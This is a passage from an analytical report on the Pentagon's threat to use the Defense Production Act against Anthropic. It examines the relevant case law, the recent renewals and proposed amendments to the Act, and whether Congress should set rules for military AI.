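If Anthropic agreed to Hegseth's terms, it would certainly lose the restrictions. If it refused and he issued the order, it would lose them at first but might get them back in court. Refusing was therefore the better choice for a company that wanted to keep the restrictions, unless the legal costs were very high.

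The threat would have been stronger if Anthropic had feared a worse order, such as one to retrain Claude or hand over its weights. Officials gave reporters different accounts of what they had in mind, and that vagueness may have helped them. But Anthropic was also more likely to defeat one of these harsher orders. The supply-chain-risk designation was a better threat because it would also cost Anthropic business with customers who had no part in the dispute.

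Giving in would also have affected other companies, because officials who have seen a threat work are likely to try it again. Joel Dodge, the Vanderbilt attorney, said that if Anthropic simply agreed to new terms, it could open "a Pandora's box" of ways for the government to control private businesses, according to the Associated Press article that Courthouse News Service ran.

### Whether the threat itself was lawful

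The closest case about informal pressure under the Act is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 1976. Eastern had ordered dozens of passenger jets and sued when they arrived late. McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War, during which officials had pressed aircraft companies to put military work first, often by asking informally instead of placing formal priority orders. A jury sided with Eastern, but the appeals court reversed the verdict. It held that informal pressure could excuse late deliveries much as a formal order would.

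The decision gives the government some support, because it treats informal pressure as a normal way of getting defense work done. It also makes such pressure more effective, because a company that can cite the pressure as a defense against claims by its other customers has less reason to insist on a formal order.

It fits Anthropic's case poorly, though. The government had wanted its planes sooner, and the Act plainly lets it demand that. Hegseth wanted new contract terms, which the Act may not let him demand. The manufacturer had also gone along with the pressure, and the lawsuit was about which of two private companies should bear the cost, so the court did not have to decide what officials may threaten when a supplier refuses.

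*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) does deal with threats. Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had allegedly told insurers at Lloyd's of London that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group's views and urge others to shun it, but may not threaten government action to punish or suppress its speech.

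Hegseth's ultimatum was a threat, since he named the penalties, set a deadline and ran the department that would carry them out. He also went beyond hard bargaining, such as a customer's threat to stop buying, by threatening to make Anthropic sell, which only a government can do.

The second half of the test is harder to meet, because *Vullo* forbids threats aimed at speech and Hegseth was demanding a contract clause. Agreeing to the clause would not have stopped Amodei from criticizing the Pentagon. A threat to force retraining would come closer to meeting the test if a court accepted that training Claude is a form of expression, but that question is unsettled, and the Pentagon may not have meant to force retraining.

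Four technology trade associations cite *Vullo* in their D.C. Circuit brief for Anthropic, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (Wolff, Das and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the Pentagon may have violated the First Amendment by "compelling the company to alter its expressive product" and by retaliating against its perceived viewpoint. The compulsion claim overstates what happened, since Anthropic did not alter its product.

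*Vullo* fits Hegseth's later ban on contractors better. Vullo allegedly pressured insurers to isolate a group she disliked, and Hegseth told military contractors to cut off Anthropic. A court would still have to find that he was reacting to Anthropic's speech, a question that divided the judges in the designation cases.

A lawsuit over the threat alone would also have achieved little. Anthropic did not give in and Hegseth did not issue an order, so a judge would have had nothing to undo. The company's losses came from the designation and the bans.

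### Uses of the Act since February

The Trump administration has used the Act often since the ultimatum, but mostly to offer companies money or let them cooperate. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Republicans created in 2025. The Energy Department has set aside up to $425 million of it to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants. In October the department added $42 million for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia.

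These projects show how loosely presidents can interpret "national defense". In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" and blames administrations of both parties.

Trump's memorandum of 11 June on voluntary agreements among munitions makers came after the war with Iran had strained US weapons stocks, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In it, Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, but he did not order anyone to produce anything.

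The next day, the Commerce Department coerced Anthropic under a different law. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The Act would have been an odd choice for this, because Title I is mainly a way to make companies supply things, and the government wanted Anthropic to stop supplying these models.

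None of these uses of the Act involved an AI developer. Officials could still make further threats in private, and a company that gave in to one would have little reason to publicize it.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December.

Congress has recently renewed the Act for only months at a time, whereas the 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years. Most of its provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, the first lapse since 1990–91, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, then used the annual defense bill to extend them to 30 September.

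The latest extension is in the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, a stopgap law that keeps most of the government running at the previous year's funding levels. Section 2004 moves the Defense Production Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed the stopgap 90–6 on 8 August and the House passed it 370–48 on 1 September. It became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

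The extension of the Defense Production Act almost certainly took effect. That article does not mention the Act, and the committee's text dates from six days before the Senate vote, but the extensions the article does list match that text. The Department of Energy also announced new Title III funding on 8 October, after the old expiry date.

Another short extension looks likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that lawmakers expected a new stopgap lasting until February or March. The White House had reportedly suggested 31 March. The Act has its own expiry date, so a new stopgap would not automatically renew it, but Congress could add a clause like the one it passed in September.

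If Congress missed the deadline, the president would lose the Title I powers until lawmakers revived them, and a threat like Hegseth's would have no basis in the Act. A few provisions never expire, including the rules on voluntary agreements and the protection from damages for companies that obey orders.

### What the House renewal bill would change

The main proposal for a longer renewal is the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with four colleagues from both parties (govinfo, *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by 13 August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

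The bill does little about AI directly. It would set up a subcommittee of officials from several agencies to study how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defense. Its general changes to Title I would matter more to a company in Anthropic's position.

In June, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) proposed adding the renewal to the annual defense bill. The amendment would have changed Title I.

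| Subject | Current law | Davidson's June text | Effect on an order like the one Hegseth threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for an order | "Necessary or appropriate" for national defense | "Necessary" for national defense | Harder to justify if other vendors are available |
| Declared emergency | Not required | Required only for controlling civilian distribution | Probably none |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 | $100,000 | Very little for a large company |
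| Agency rules | Commerce can overrule a supplier's refusal | Agencies could also waive or revise "relevant regulations" to buy critical technology faster | Could make refusing harder |

Davidson's bill puts its emergency requirement in section 101(b), which covers only control of the civilian market, so the Pentagon could still place an order for its own use without a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes the requirement more broadly, as a condition on Title I in general. Even that broader requirement might not restrain a president much, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

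Removing "or appropriate" would do more, because Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors would then count against the order itself. But the president would still judge what is necessary.

The power to waive regulations could work against suppliers. An agency might claim that a supplier's right to insist on its usual terms slows the purchase of a critical technology. Davidson's text does not define which regulations are "relevant".

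The House passed the defense bill 216–212 on 22 July and sent it to the Senate, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Calvert-led priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). It is unclear whether the bill included Davidson's text.

### The failed amendment on AI companies

Days after the talks collapsed, Democrats in both chambers were preparing a response, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). On 4 March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, offered an amendment to the renewal bill. It would have barred agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to supply high-risk technology for uses that could harm Americans. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that the committee rejected it 16–25, along party lines.

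Liccardo accepted that the Pentagon could ignore Anthropic's advice or buy from someone else, but he objected to it punishing the company for asking for safeguards. He said that when the company that builds a fighter jet tells the government when to use the brakes, the government should listen. His speech, published by his office in *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026), also warned that people cannot speak honestly about AI's dangers if they fear retaliation. He said the Pentagon had "invoked" the Act, but it had only threatened to.

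Davidson called the amendment "out of place" in a bill that usually has bipartisan support, and said Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI. French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the committee, was worried about "undercutting all government authority". He said the government will always buy things for uses that someone objects to, and that this does not make it retaliatory.

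Hill's point is fair for ordinary purchasing, but Liccardo's amendment concerned what the government does after a supplier refuses. Hill also said that the Act "should be trying to manage scarcity". That is a good argument against using it as Hegseth threatened to, because the Pentagon had not claimed that Claude was in short supply.

The amendment would have restricted use of the designation more than use of the Act, because it targeted retaliation and the government could have described an order to supply Claude as a purchase. A company would then have had to prove that the order was retaliation.

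### Who should set the rules for military AI

Rozenshtein blamed the dispute on Congress for not setting substantive rules for military AI. If laws on autonomous weapons and surveillance had been in place, he argued, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and Hegseth would never have threatened to use the Act. He thought the question of which values to build into military AI was too important to leave to "a Cold War-era production statute".

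This would be right if Congress banned agencies from analyzing purchased data on Americans in bulk. "All lawful uses" would then no longer include the practice, and Anthropic could sign the clause without giving up much. If Congress expressly allowed it, Anthropic would probably still refuse, and the Pentagon could again threaten to compel it. But elected representatives would at least have considered the question, which would weaken Anthropic's case for deciding it by contract.

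The practical objection is that Congress may not act. Liccardo dismissed the Pentagon's promise to follow the law, saying "there is no law", but he also told the public not to expect one soon, since Congress had failed to pass a basic data privacy law in 30 years. Its smaller steps on military AI would leave the main questions open. For example, Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would require the Pentagon to review the catastrophic risks of its advanced AI but would not limit how the Pentagon uses it.

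Supporters of broad presidential powers argue that the president has to respond to emergencies Congress cannot foresee. Their best example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when some members of Congress urged Trump to use the Act more quickly than he did, according to the Congressional Research Service. A law that listed every permitted use might have left out ventilators, and one written for today's AI models could be out of date within a year.

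That argument strongly supports letting the president decide quickly what the military needs and who must supply it first. It gives much weaker support for letting him rewrite a supplier's usage terms, which he rarely needs to do in an emergency. Congress could keep the first power and clarify the second by stating whether the "conditions" on an allocation can include how the government uses a product. Davidson's text leaves that wording unchanged.
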